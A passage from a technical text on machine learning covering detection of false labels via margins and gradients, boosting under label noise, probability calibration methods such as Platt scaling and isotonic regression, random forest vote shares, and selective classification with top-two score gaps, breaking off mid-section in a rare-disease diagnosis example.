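Gradients contain evidence of false labels even after a network has memorised them. An example's gradient equals (1 − p) times a second factor, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. Memorisation drives p towards 1 and shrinks the gradient, but dividing the gradient by its size cancels the factor 1 − p. The result shows which weights the example would change most. Li, Fan and colleagues compare this pattern with the average pattern for each label, and flag an example if its pattern fits better after relabelling. On the 40-epoch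 network, this method found 72% of the false labels, compared with about 1% for negative margins, and 97% of its flags were right.

### Boosting on false labels

AdaBoost gives each training example a weight proportional to e^(−m), where m is its raw margin. Suppose 10% of the labels are false and the first voter has learned the true rule. The examples it gets wrong are then the falsely labelled ones, and they make up half the total weight in the next round. The second voter therefore has to fit some of the false labels to do better than chance.

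The AdaBoost weight of an example that every voter gets wrong grows by a factor of e^(2α) per round relative to that of an example every voter gets right. If the weighted error is 0.3 in each round, this factor is 2.33 per round, or about 69 over five rounds. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) lists these weights among the signals people have used to find false labels. Sorting examples by AdaBoost weight is equivalent to sorting them by margin.

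At m = −10, LogitBoost's logistic loss is only about 10, while AdaBoost's loss is about 22,000. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) concludes that LogitBoost is much more robust to false labels. But if a loss is convex and falls as the margin rises, it is at least as steep at −10 as at −1, so the example with the most negative margin always gets at least as much weight as any other. Long and Servedio proved that random label noise can make any boosting algorithm with a convex loss fail. Their theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they happen on every noisy data set, though some of the later papers quoted in *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) treat it as a general verdict on convex losses.

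Freund's BrownBoost uses a non-convex loss and stops fitting examples that remain misclassified for too long. The user chooses a time budget c, and the algorithm weights each example by e^(−(m + s)²/c), where m is the example's margin and s is the time left. With c = 4 and s = 1, margins of −1, −3 and −5 get weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.02. AdaBoost would give them weights of 2.7, 20 and 148. A smaller budget increases the number of examples that BrownBoost stops fitting. Experiments in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) support the claim that BrownBoost withstands random false labels, although LogitBoost did equally well in an earlier comparison.

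Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, apply a similar idea to neural networks. One of their losses is zero whenever the network gives an example's recorded label a probability below a cut-off, so that example does not affect training. They use the ordinary loss for the first epoch because an untrained network's probabilities are uninformative. In nearly all their tests, networks trained with their losses were better at finding false labels than networks trained with other robust losses.

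### False, rare and random labels

It makes sense to stop trying to fit an example if its label is wrong, but a correctly labelled example can also have a low or negative margin if it is a rare case, such as a dog of an unusual breed. Another possible cause is that the features do not determine the label, so the label is inherently random.

Rare cases are easiest to confuse with false labels early in training. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, Li, Fan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the examples had a negative margin after two epochs, even though they counted none of the labels as false. Following the predictions over the course of training helps to separate the two. In the experiments of Li, Zheng and colleagues, the classifier often got difficult but correctly labelled images wrong at first and right later, while its predictions usually continued to differ from false labels. Adding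 more examples of the same kind also raises the margin of a rare case. Discarding rare cases by mistake can be harmful, because they may be the only examples from which a classifier can learn about a small group.

More data does not help when the label is random. George and colleagues ask whether an example is mislabelled if its label has a 1% probability for that input, and they count any label below some probability threshold as mislabelled. This is convenient for training a classifier to predict the most likely label, but a correctly recorded label can then count as an error.

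Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. In a group of 1,000 patients with identical features, 700 return, and the hospital records every outcome correctly. The best possible classifier predicts "returns" for all of them and is wrong about 300, who have negative margins even though their labels are correct. If a reviewer mistook those 300 labels for errors and changed them to "returns", a classifier trained on the result would estimate the group's risk of return at 100% instead of 70%.

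Now suppose a clerk reverses 5% of the labels at random. Of the 300 patients who stayed away, 285 keep the right label, and 35 of those who returned now have the wrong one. These 320 patients have negative margins, but only 35 of them, or 11%, are wrongly labelled. Another 15 wrongly labelled patients have positive margins. Since all the patients have the same features, they have the same score at every stage of training, and the 320 have the same margin. Neither averaging over epochs nor holding examples out can therefore distinguish the 35 wrongly labelled patients from the other 285.

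The data do not even show that there are any errors. The group now has 680 "returns" labels, just as it would if 68% of the patients had really returned and the clerk had made no mistakes. We can distinguish these two situations by checking the labels against the hospital's admission records, but not by any calculation from the features and labels alone.

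## Turning a margin or a vote share into a probability

The hospital in the last example needs the 70% figure because its staff cannot work out how many beds to keep free from the label "returns" alone. A classifier's score or vote share might supply such a figure, depending first on the loss used in training. With some losses, the conditional class probability at an input can be computed from the best score there, while with others the best score shows only which label is more likely.

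### The best score at a given probability

Let p be the probability of the label +1 at an input x, and suppose the classifier is free to give x any score f. The margin is then f with probability p and −f with probability 1 − p, so a loss L has the expected value

p L(f) + (1 − p) L(−f).

For the logistic loss, the slope of this expression in f is

((1 − p) e^f − p) / (1 + e^f),

which is zero when e^f = p/(1 − p). The best score is therefore ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the label +1. For the exponential loss the slope is (1 − p) e^f − p e^(−f), which is zero when e^(2f) = p/(1 − p), so the best score is half the log-odds.

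With the hinge loss, the expected loss for f between −1 and +1 is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f), or 1 − (2p − 1) f. When p is above one half, this falls linearly as f rises. Once f passes 1, the loss for the label +1 is zero while the loss for the label −1 keeps growing, so the expected loss rises again. The best score is therefore exactly +1 for every p between one half and 1, and −1 for every p between 0 and one half.

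| Probability p | Logistic: log-odds | Exponential: half the log-odds | Squared error: 2p − 1 | Hinge: sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 1 |

An ideal hinge-trained score is the same at p = 0.7 and p = 0.9, so no formula can recover p from it. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) describes the hinge loss as the only convex loss it considers that solves the classification problem without implicitly estimating a probability. The score is enough for choosing a label, but planning beds requires a probability.

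The other columns can be inverted to give a probability. A logistic score f corresponds to p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and an exponential score f to p = 1/(1 + e^(−2f)). *Boosting Algorithms* (2008) accordingly interprets AdaBoost's output as an estimate of half the log-odds. The factor of 2 comes from writing the exponential loss as e^(−m). *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* (2012) uses e^(−m/2), which makes the best score the full log-odds.

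These results assume that the true distribution is known and that every score can be set separately. Neither holds for a real support vector machine. If its score is a linear function of the features, it cannot jump from −1 to +1 at the boundary, so it also takes values between and beyond these, which may well rise with p. But the hinge loss does not determine what probability a score of 0.4 corresponds to.

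### One boosted classifier, several probabilities

Suppose AdaBoost gives an email a weighted vote sum of 1.5 in favour of "spam", and its vote weights add up to 5. The voting margin for "spam" is 1.5/5 = 0.3, so the vote share is 0.65. The formula for the exponential loss gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2 × 1.5)), or about 0.95. Omitting the factor of 2 would give about 0.82.

Doubling every vote weight raises the vote sum to 3 and the total weight to 10. The vote share is still 0.65, but the logistic estimate rises to 0.998. The estimated chance of error therefore falls from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 400, although the voters' answers and the ensemble's predictions haven't changed.

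| | Original weights | Doubled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote sum | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total weight | 5 | 10 |
| Vote share | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Logistic estimate | 0.95 | 0.998 |

Dividing by the total weight thus removes the score's scale, which the logistic formula uses. In theory the scale matters because the ideal score is half the log-odds, and doubling the weights moves the score away from that value. This favours 0.95 over 0.998, but only if training has brought the score close to its ideal value. The vote share has no such derivation for AdaBoost. The logistic probability and the vote share both rise with the vote sum, so they rank this classifier's emails in the same order, and the votes alone don't show which is closer to the truth.

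One can estimate the probability that an email with a vote sum of 1.5 is spam by collecting labelled emails that the classifier has not trained on, picking those with a vote sum near 1.5, and calculating the fraction that are spam. Platt scaling and isotonic regression use labelled emails to fit a function that converts any score into a probability.

### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines. Training the same kind of classifier on a likelihood would have provided them, but its score would then have depended on many more of the training examples. He instead left the support vector machine as it was and fitted an S-shaped curve to its scores afterwards:

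1. Set aside some labelled examples, the calibration set, and compute the trained classifier's score s for each.
2. Replace the label +1 by the target (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and the label −1 by 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples in the set.
3. Find the numbers A and B for which q = 1/(1 + e^(As + B)) fits the targets t best, by minimising the sum of −t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q).
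4. For a new input, insert its score into the fitted curve.

With 10 positive and 30 negative examples, the targets are 0.917 and 0.031. Without this adjustment, if every positive example in the calibration set scored above every negative one, the curve would become infinitely steep and every new probability would be 0 or 1.

Suppose the fit to a set of vote shares gives A = −8 and B = 4. A share of 0.5 then becomes a probability of 0.5, a share of 0.65 becomes 0.77, and a share of 0.8 becomes 0.92. Doubling all the scores halves the fitted A and leaves every probability the same, so the scale of the weights, which moved the logistic estimate from 0.95 to 0.998, no longer affects the result.

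The fitted curve can also move the decision threshold. With A = −8 and B = 4.8, the probability is one half at a vote share of 0.6. An email with 55% of the votes for "spam" gets a probability of only 0.40, so the majority vote and the calibrated probability give different labels.

Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that the fitting problem in step 3 is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. They also found a mistake in Platt's published pseudocode, and the corrected code still had numerical problems. On one of their two data sets, it caused an average of 589 overflow errors per run, while their own algorithm caused none.

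The calibration examples must be new to the classifier. A boosted ensemble may get every training example right, and a curve fitted to those scores would make it look nearly infallible. Cross-validation avoids having to reserve data for calibration. It splits the data into, say, three parts, trains on two and scores the third, and repeats this until every part has scores. The curve is then fitted to all of them.

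### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression does not assume an S-shaped curve. It assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all functions with that property, it picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the labels, coded as 1 and 0. The standard algorithm is short:

1. Sort the calibration examples by score, and start with each example's label as its own estimate.
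2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two groups and give both their average label.
3. Repeat until no estimate is higher than the one after it.

Take eight calibration examples:

| Score | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Final estimate | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

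The 1 at 0.40 comes before a 0, so the algorithm merges those two examples at their average, 0.50. The 1 at 0.60 also comes before a 0, so the algorithm merges them at 0.50 too. This second average is lower than the 1 at 0.55, so the algorithm adds that example to the group, which raises the average to 0.67.

The method uses only the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the result unchanged. For the same reason, it cannot correct a wrong order. If examples with higher scores are less likely to be positive than examples with lower scores, it can only average the two groups together.

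The table's main weakness is at its ends. A new input with a score of 0.95 gets a probability of 1 based on a single example. If the true label is −1, the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, is infinite.

Venn–Abers calibration reduces this problem by running isotonic regression twice for each new input, once with the input added as a negative example and once as a positive one. For the score of 0.95, the two runs give 0.6 and 1. A standard formula combines them into 0.68, a much more cautious estimate from the same eight examples.

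### What calibration did for boosted trees

In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared these conversions on eight two-class problems. They boosted ten styles of decision tree for up to 2,048 rounds and decision stumps for up to 8,192, then tested the best models on large separate test sets. The table gives the mean cross-entropy, also called the average log loss. Lower values are better. "Raw" means the vote share itself.

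| Voters | Raw | Platt | Isotonic | Logistic formula | Boosting with logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 0.607 | 0.464 | 0.466 | 0.469 | 0.491 |
| Full trees | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.560 | 0.499 |

For stumps, the formula from theory worked about as well as a fitted curve, and it needed no calibration data. For full trees, it was worse than using the raw scores. When boosted trees had to tell the letters A to M from N to Z, their cross-entropy was 0.390 with raw scores, 0.145 with Platt scaling and 0.526 with the formula.

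The formula fails because full trees can separate the training data. Once a combination of trees gets every training example right, scaling up all its weights always lowers the exponential loss, so the loss has no minimum and the scores keep growing. Put differently, most inputs occur only once in a training set, so the observed frequency of the label at such an input is 100%, and half the log-odds of 100% is infinite. Stumps are usually too simple to separate the data, so their scores stay finite.

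Suppose the total weight has grown to 40 and the voting margin for "spam" on a new email is again 0.3. The vote sum is then 12, and the formula gives a probability of about 4 in 100 billion that the email is legitimate. If it is legitimate, the log loss is about 24 in natural logarithms, compared with 1.05 if the vote share of 0.65 had been used as the probability of spam.

Training on the logistic loss did not help the full trees much either. The log-odds minimises the expected loss, but trees that separate the training data still push the score towards infinity. A loss whose minimiser determines p is therefore enough only if the classifier cannot fit every training label or is kept from doing so.

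The vote shares were wrong in the opposite direction. After 1,024 rounds, they stayed away from 0 and 1 on seven of the eight problems, even where nearly all inputs of that kind had the same label. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana connect this to AdaBoost's tendency, described earlier, to give up some margin on easy examples to gain margin on hard ones. An input that is almost certainly spam may get a vote share of only 0.75. Plotting the observed frequency against the vote share gives an S-shape, which is why Platt's curve suits boosting. Their 2005 paper, *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, contrasts this with naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent and pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

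Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression when the calibration set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. It fits only two parameters, so it is less likely to overfit than isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing step function. After calibration, boosted trees gave better probabilities than the nine other methods in the study. Bagged trees and neural networks were already well calibrated, and calibration made the neural networks' probabilities slightly worse.

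The advice from these older results does not apply to every current classifier. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 2,000 experiments with dozens of calibration methods. The experiments compared methods by how often each beat a randomly chosen rival on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. On two-class tabular data with established models, including random forests and three modern boosting libraries, the uncalibrated probabilities won about half the time, and the best calibration method won only about 60% of the time. On two-class image tasks with neural networks, the uncalibrated probabilities won less than 20% of the time, so calibration clearly helped there.

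Berta and colleagues found that Platt scaling worked well when applied to the log-odds of the predicted probability, but made the results worse on the established tabular models when applied to the probability itself. Only the log-odds version can leave a correct probability unchanged, which it does when the S-curve's parameters are A = −1 and B = 0.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested 21 classifiers on two-class tabular data. Platt scaling lowered the log loss in only 49.8% of cases, though by 9.75% on average, which suggests the gains were larger than the losses. It generally made CatBoost, a modern boosting library, worse. Part of the harm may come from training on fewer examples, since some were set aside for calibration.

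Boosted trees and forests still need correction in some settings. For example, users sometimes give the rarer label extra weight in training, which distorts the probabilities. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) examined five such models for predicting which customers will leave a telephone company, and found that isotonic regression was the best calibration method for four of them. The safest rule is to compare the log loss or Brier score on separate examples before and after calibration.

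### Vote shares in random forests

A random forest's vote share is the probability that a randomly grown tree votes for a label, which need not equal the probability that the label is right. The share looks more like a probability than AdaBoost's does, because each tree has one vote.

In *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, Olson and Wyner (2018) show the difference with a simulation. They drew 1,000 training points with 50 features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The label was positive with probability 0.3 if the first feature was negative and 0.7 otherwise, and the other 49 features were noise. No classifier can have an error rate below 30% on this problem. They then grew two forests that differed in how many randomly chosen features the algorithm considered at each split.

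| Features considered per split | Error rate | Vote shares for the positive label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, the best possible | pushed towards 0.5 |
| 30 | 30%, the best possible | centred near 0.3 and 0.7 |

This happens because a fully grown tree votes for the label of the training points in the leaf that the input reaches. For an input on the positive side of zero, if those points were always on that side too, about 70% of them would have positive labels, and about 70% of the votes would be positive. With 30 candidates per split, the first feature is available at 60% of splits, and the trees usually use it. With one candidate, it is available at only 2%, so many leaves contain points from the other side of zero.

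Suppose 60% of the deciding points come from the correct side and 40% from the wrong one. The expected vote share is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. With enough trees, the majority still reliably picks the right label, so the error rate doesn't rise. But when the label is positive, the forest's voting margin is 0.08 instead of 0.4.

Olson and Wyner compare a forest to a weighted average of nearby labels. Two points count as near if they often land in the same leaf. The number of features per split determines the shape of this neighbourhood. A good neighbourhood is narrow along the features that affect the probability and wide along the rest.

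Vote shares can also be too extreme. If every tree is a stump that splits near zero on the first feature, all of them vote for the positive label whenever that feature is positive. The vote share is then 1 instead of the true probability of 0.7, and adding more trees that make the same split doesn't change it. Averaging the stumps' leaf proportions instead of counting their votes gives nearly the right answer, because about 70% of the training points in the leaf for positive values have the positive label.

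### Tuning a forest or calibrating it

If a forest's settings have this much influence, choosing them well may make calibration unnecessary. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, tested this on 30 real two-class data sets. They compared a default forest of 100 trees, a forest of 500 trees, a 100-tree forest with tuned settings, and several calibration methods. They fitted the calibration curves on one tenth of the data. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across 20 bins of predictions. All figures are means over the 30 data sets, and lower is better.

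| Method | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default forest, 100 trees | 0.086 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
| Large forest, 500 trees | 0.085 | 0.303 | 0.081 |
| Tuned forest, 100 trees | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| Platt scaling | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 1.022 | 0.080 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.095 | 0.309 | 0.064 |

No method is best on all three measures. Platt scaling has the lowest log loss but the highest calibration error, and Venn–Abers has the lowest calibration error but a poor Brier score. Isotonic regression's log loss of 1.02 is worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%. Several of the data sets had only a few hundred examples, so a tenth of the data was only a few dozen, which makes steps at 0 and 1 likely, as in the eight-example table.

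The tuned forest's mean Brier score is misleading because of one data set, a collection of brain-wave recordings, on which it scored 0.200. On the same data, the default forest scored 0.068 and the three calibration methods in the table scored about 0.18. Without that data set, the tuned forest's mean is 0.084, the lowest of all. Shaker and Hüllermeier conclude that a well-tuned forest does as well as the leading calibration methods or better, and the Brier scores on the remaining 29 data sets support this. The poor result on the brain-wave data is a reason to check a tuned forest against the default before relying on it.

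Their simulations tested this more directly, because the true probabilities were known. The tuned forest came closer to the true probabilities than any calibration method did, even when the calibration set was as large as the training set. Tree depth was one important setting. In another simulation, forests with a maximum depth of 4 gave better probabilities than those with a maximum depth of 2 or 8. Shallow trees group together inputs with different probabilities, and deep trees estimate each group's probability from too few examples.

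Users can calibrate a forest without setting aside training data by fitting the calibration curve to out-of-bag votes. For all three calibration methods in the table, this gave a better Brier score and log loss than using a separate calibration set.

### Large margins against honest probabilities

Even a perfect probability can produce small margins. Take inputs where the label is +1 with probability 0.7, and an ensemble whose vote share for +1 is exactly 0.7. The margin is +0.4 on the 70% of examples with the label +1 and −0.4 on the rest, so its average is

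0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16.

If all the voters choose +1 instead, the margins are +1 and −1 and the average rises to 0.4. In general, a vote share of s gives an average margin of (2s − 1)(2p − 1). This is linear in s, so the average margin is highest at s = 1 whenever p is above one half.

| Vote share for +1 | Margins | Average margin | Brier score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
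| 0.9 | +0.8 and −0.8 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | +1 and −1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | infinite |

The Brier score and the log loss are lowest when the predicted probability equals the true probability, whereas overstating confidence can raise the average margin. All three ensembles make the same predictions and are wrong 30% of the time, so their error rates do not distinguish them.

The conflict is sharper for an algorithm designed to make every training margin positive. A training example labeled −1 has a positive margin only if the vote share for +1 is below one half, but the true probability of +1 is 0.7. The vote share is therefore wrong as a probability on the 30% of training examples labeled −1. An ensemble with exact shares has no training margin above 0.4 on these inputs, so the 1998 margin theorem gives it no useful guarantee at θ = 0.5.

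When every label is nearly certain, aiming for large margins barely conflicts with estimating probabilities accurately. At p = 0.99, a vote share equal to p gives an average margin of 0.96, and the highest possible average is 0.98. Large margins are therefore a reasonable aim for reading printed letters, but a poor one for predicting which patients will return to hospital, because that outcome is much less certain.

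### A calibrated group and a single case

Suppose the filter is perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 80% of the emails with a stated probability of 0.8 are spam. Half of these emails may come from unknown senders and have a true probability of 0.95, and the other half may come from known senders and have a true probability of 0.65. The average is 0.8, but the filter's stated probability is off by 0.15 for each of these emails.

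Shaker and Hüllermeier call the cost of this the grouping loss. For the Brier score, the expected loss splits into three parts:

- the calibration loss, from the gap between the stated probability and the group's true rate, which is zero here;
- the grouping loss, from the differences between the members of the group, which is 0.15² = 0.0225;
- the loss that remains even if one knows every true probability, which is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.1375.

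The losses add up to 0.16. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can lower only the calibration loss. Both compute the new probability from the score alone, so they give two emails with the same score the same probability. A classifier would need to use the sender to tell those emails apart.

The weakness of group calibration is clearest when there is only one group, as with the filter described earlier that gives every email the same 0.7 chance of being spam. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, a model that always predicted the overall frequency of the label had the best average rank of the 21 models on one measure of calibration error. Berta and colleagues compare methods by the Brier score because it also penalises a method for discarding information.

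Smaller groups bring the stated probability closer to each email's own probability, but they make the stated probability harder to check. In a group of 1,000 emails with a true rate of 80%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. In a group of ten, it is 13 points. A group of one email has an observed rate of 0% or 100%, and either is possible whether the email's true probability was 0.65, 0.8 or 0.95.

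## Using margins to decide which predictions to trust

A mail service that passes its spam filter's doubtful emails to a human reviewer needs to rank the filter's predictions by how likely they are to be right and choose a cutoff below which the reviewer decides. It does not need the probability that each email is spam. A classifier that leaves some cases unanswered in this way is called a selective classifier. Calibrating its scores with an increasing function usually makes no difference, because the order of the predictions stays the same.

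### Coverage and selective risk

Let c(x) be the confidence score used to rank cases, and suppose the classifier makes a prediction only when c(x) is at least a threshold t. Its coverage is the share of cases for which it makes a prediction, P(c(x) ≥ t). Its selective risk is its error rate on those cases, P(wrong | c(x) ≥ t).

In this example, ten emails are sorted from the most to the least confident prediction, and the filter gets the sixth and ninth wrong. The last column shows the results for a perfect order, with both errors at the end.

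| Emails answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk in a perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It does not always rise steadily, but it always ends at the classifier's ordinary error rate, however the predictions are ordered. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages. Here it is 8.6%, compared with 3.1% for the perfect order. A more accurate classifier has a lower AURC even with a mediocre order, so a fair comparison of confidence scores uses the same classifier for all of them.

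Choosing t for a given coverage requires only unlabelled cases, because one just counts the scores above t, but choosing t for a given selective risk requires labelled cases.

### The top-two gap as log-odds

With two labels, the size of the functional margin is the natural confidence score. With more, the main candidates are the top-two gap of the raw scores and the highest softmax probability. Softmax is the formula that most neural networks use to turn scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

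p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Number the labels so that z₁ is the highest score and z₂ the second highest. Dividing p₁ by p₂ cancels the denominator and leaves e^(z₁ − z₂), so

ln(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂.

The top-two gap is therefore the log-odds of the leading label against the runner-up, as softmax computes them. Rescaling all the scores, as noted earlier, does not change the order by gap but can change the order by highest softmax probability, which depends on the distance to every other label:

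p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)) + e^(−(z₁ − z₃)) + …).

Compare an input A with scores (2, 0, −10) and an input B with scores (2.3, 0, 0):

| Confidence score | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.881 | 0.833 | A |
| The same after tripling all scores | 0.9975 | 0.9980 | B |
| Top-two gap | 2 | 2.3 | B |
| The same after tripling all scores | 6 | 6.9 | B |

A has one serious rival label and B has two. At the original scale, the softmax odds that the leading label is right are e² = 7.4 to 1 for A and e^2.3/2 = 5.0 to 1 for B. Tripling the scale raises the odds to 403 to 1 for A and 496 to 1 for B, so B now ranks higher because its slightly larger lead outweighs its second rival. Liang and colleagues prove that the softmax order approaches the order by gap as the scale grows without limit.

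A stable order can still be the wrong one. If the original softmax probabilities are accurate, A is right more often than B, and the gap ranks them the wrong way round. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, work out when each score is best. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. Applied here, it says that the best order ranks each input by how common it is among correct predictions, divided by how common it is among wrong ones. If q is the probability that the prediction is right for input x, and a is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule turns this ratio into

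(q / (1 − q)) × ((1 − a) / a).

The second factor is the same for every input, so ranking by q is optimal. The highest softmax probability gives this ranking if it equals q for each input, which is a stronger condition than calibration over groups. The gap ranks inputs by p₁/p₂, whereas the odds of being right are p₁/(p₂ + p₃ + …). These ratios are nearly equal when the third and lower labels have little probability. In that case, the gap has an advantage because it still ranks inputs correctly when all the scores are too large by the same unknown factor, a common fault in neural networks.

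### Tests on altered data

In 2024, Liang and colleagues tested both scores on the image classifier EVA. They used ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels, together with digitally corrupted copies and photographs of things that fit none of the labels, so that every prediction on them is wrong. The table gives the average selective risk in per cent, either over all coverages or only over those up to 10%.

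| Confidence score | Ordinary, all coverages | Ordinary, up to 10% | All three kinds, all coverages | All three kinds, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | 2.39 | 0.16 | 5.43 | 0.34 |
| Gap after dividing each score by its weights' length | 2.43 | 0.27 | 5.43 | 0.48 |
| Highest softmax probability | 3.38 | 3.20 | 6.56 | 5.21 |
| Highest raw score | 4.57 | 5.53 | 8.33 | 9.53 |

The gap helped most at low coverage. The predictions softmax ranked highest were wrong about as often as those it accepted at higher coverages, so a user who wanted only the safest answers would have gained little from using softmax. Dividing by the length of the weights made no consistent difference.

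The advantage did not appear on every task. On animal photographs from camera traps, softmax had a lower risk at coverages up to 10% (1.45% against 1.63%), and the two methods were nearly equal overall. On Amazon review star ratings, softmax had a slightly lower risk over all coverages (12.3% against 12.5%).

Heng and Soh added a signal based on the features that a network computes just before its scores. It compares an input's distance to nearby training examples that the classifier got right with its distance to nearby ones it got wrong. They tested it on EVA and on a version of CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with text descriptions. The figures are AURC in per cent, averaged over ImageNet and mixtures of ImageNet with altered images.

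| Confidence score | CLIP, 7 test sets | EVA, 4 test sets | Amazon reviews, including new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 8.43 | 5.43 | 13.9 |
| Top-two gap | 5.67 | 4.11 | 14.1 |
| Neighbour distances | 5.89 | 4.31 | 14.2 |
| Neighbour distances plus gap | 5.01 | 4.00 | 13.8 |

The gap again beat softmax on images and narrowly lost to it on reviews. Distances alone beat the gap on some sets, such as ordinary ImageNet with CLIP (an AURC of 4.60% against 4.83%), and the combination was better than either in all three columns. But the combination needs labelled examples. With only 0.1% of the ImageNet training examples, about one per label, its AURC on ordinary ImageNet was 4.81%, almost the same as the gap's.

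Training a network to abstain is not clearly better than ranking its predictions by score. Liang and colleagues found that a trained abstention score did about as well as the gap on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular data sets and found none clearly best.

### Who gets an answer

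A selective classifier can have a low overall risk and still leave most of one group unanswered. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, studied this with three CLIP-type models on two data sets. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and NICO++ shows 60 kinds of object in six settings. They set each threshold so that the model answered about 80% of the images, then measured the coverage shortfall, the overall coverage minus the lowest group's coverage.

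| OpenAI's CLIP | Shortfall, top-two gap | Shortfall, highest raw score | Selective risk, top-two gap | Selective risk, highest raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 13.3 points | 4.2 points | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| NICO++ | 6.1 points | 6.4 points | 6.6% | 10.9% |

On Waterbirds, using the gap between the top two scores to decide when to answer gave fewer errors, but the classifier answered much less often for one of the groups. The highest raw score equals the average of the top two scores plus half the gap, and most of the information about the groups was in the gap. Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds to find out why. Switching between land and water moved the margin 1.67 times as much as switching to another background of the same type, so a large gap partly reflected the fact that a bird was in its usual surroundings.

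The highest raw score is not a reliable fix for uneven coverage. Mixing random numbers into the gap also evens out coverage but causes more errors, so any fairer score should do better than that. The highest raw score did so on Waterbirds, but on NICO++ with OpenAI's CLIP, a randomised gap was at least as good on both shortfall and risk.

### A test on rare diseases

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examine a diagnostic program whose first answer is usually wrong. The program ranks possible explanations for a patient's recorded findings, such as seizures or short stature, and must then either endorse its first suggestion or refer the case for review. The researchers drew 2,000 patient records from a collection of 10,374. In 939 of these, the disease was ultra-rare, affecting fewer than one person in 100,000.

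The program's base accuracy limits what any confidence score can achieve. Suppose that its first suggestion is right in a share p of N cases and that it answers a share c of them. It answers cN cases, and at most pN of those answers can be right, so

selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c).

Eight small language models that a hospital could run itself were right in at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases. At 10% coverage, where a model answers only the tenth of cases it is most confident about, their selective accuracy therefore cannot exceed 46%. Better ranking or recalibration of the confidence scores cannot raise this limit, because there are too few right answers. Larger models from DeepSeek were right in 15.8% to 22.4% of the cases, so their selective accuracy at the same coverage could in principle reach 100%.

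Exomiser, a program that clinicians use to rank genes, was right in 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases when it had only the patients' findings. Among the 10% of cases with the largest gap between the top two scores, it was right in 29.0%, so most of the suggestions selected this way were still wrong. That estimate is rough because it rests on only about 94 cases, and its interval runs from 17.7% to 42.7%. The top score alone was useless for choosing which suggestions to trust. Accuracy in the tenth of cases with the highest top scores was between 0% and 4.3%, depending on how one broke the many ties.

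Jiang and colleagues explain the gap's advantage by splitting the score of a candidate d for a case x into two parts:

s(d, x) = b(x) + r(d, x).

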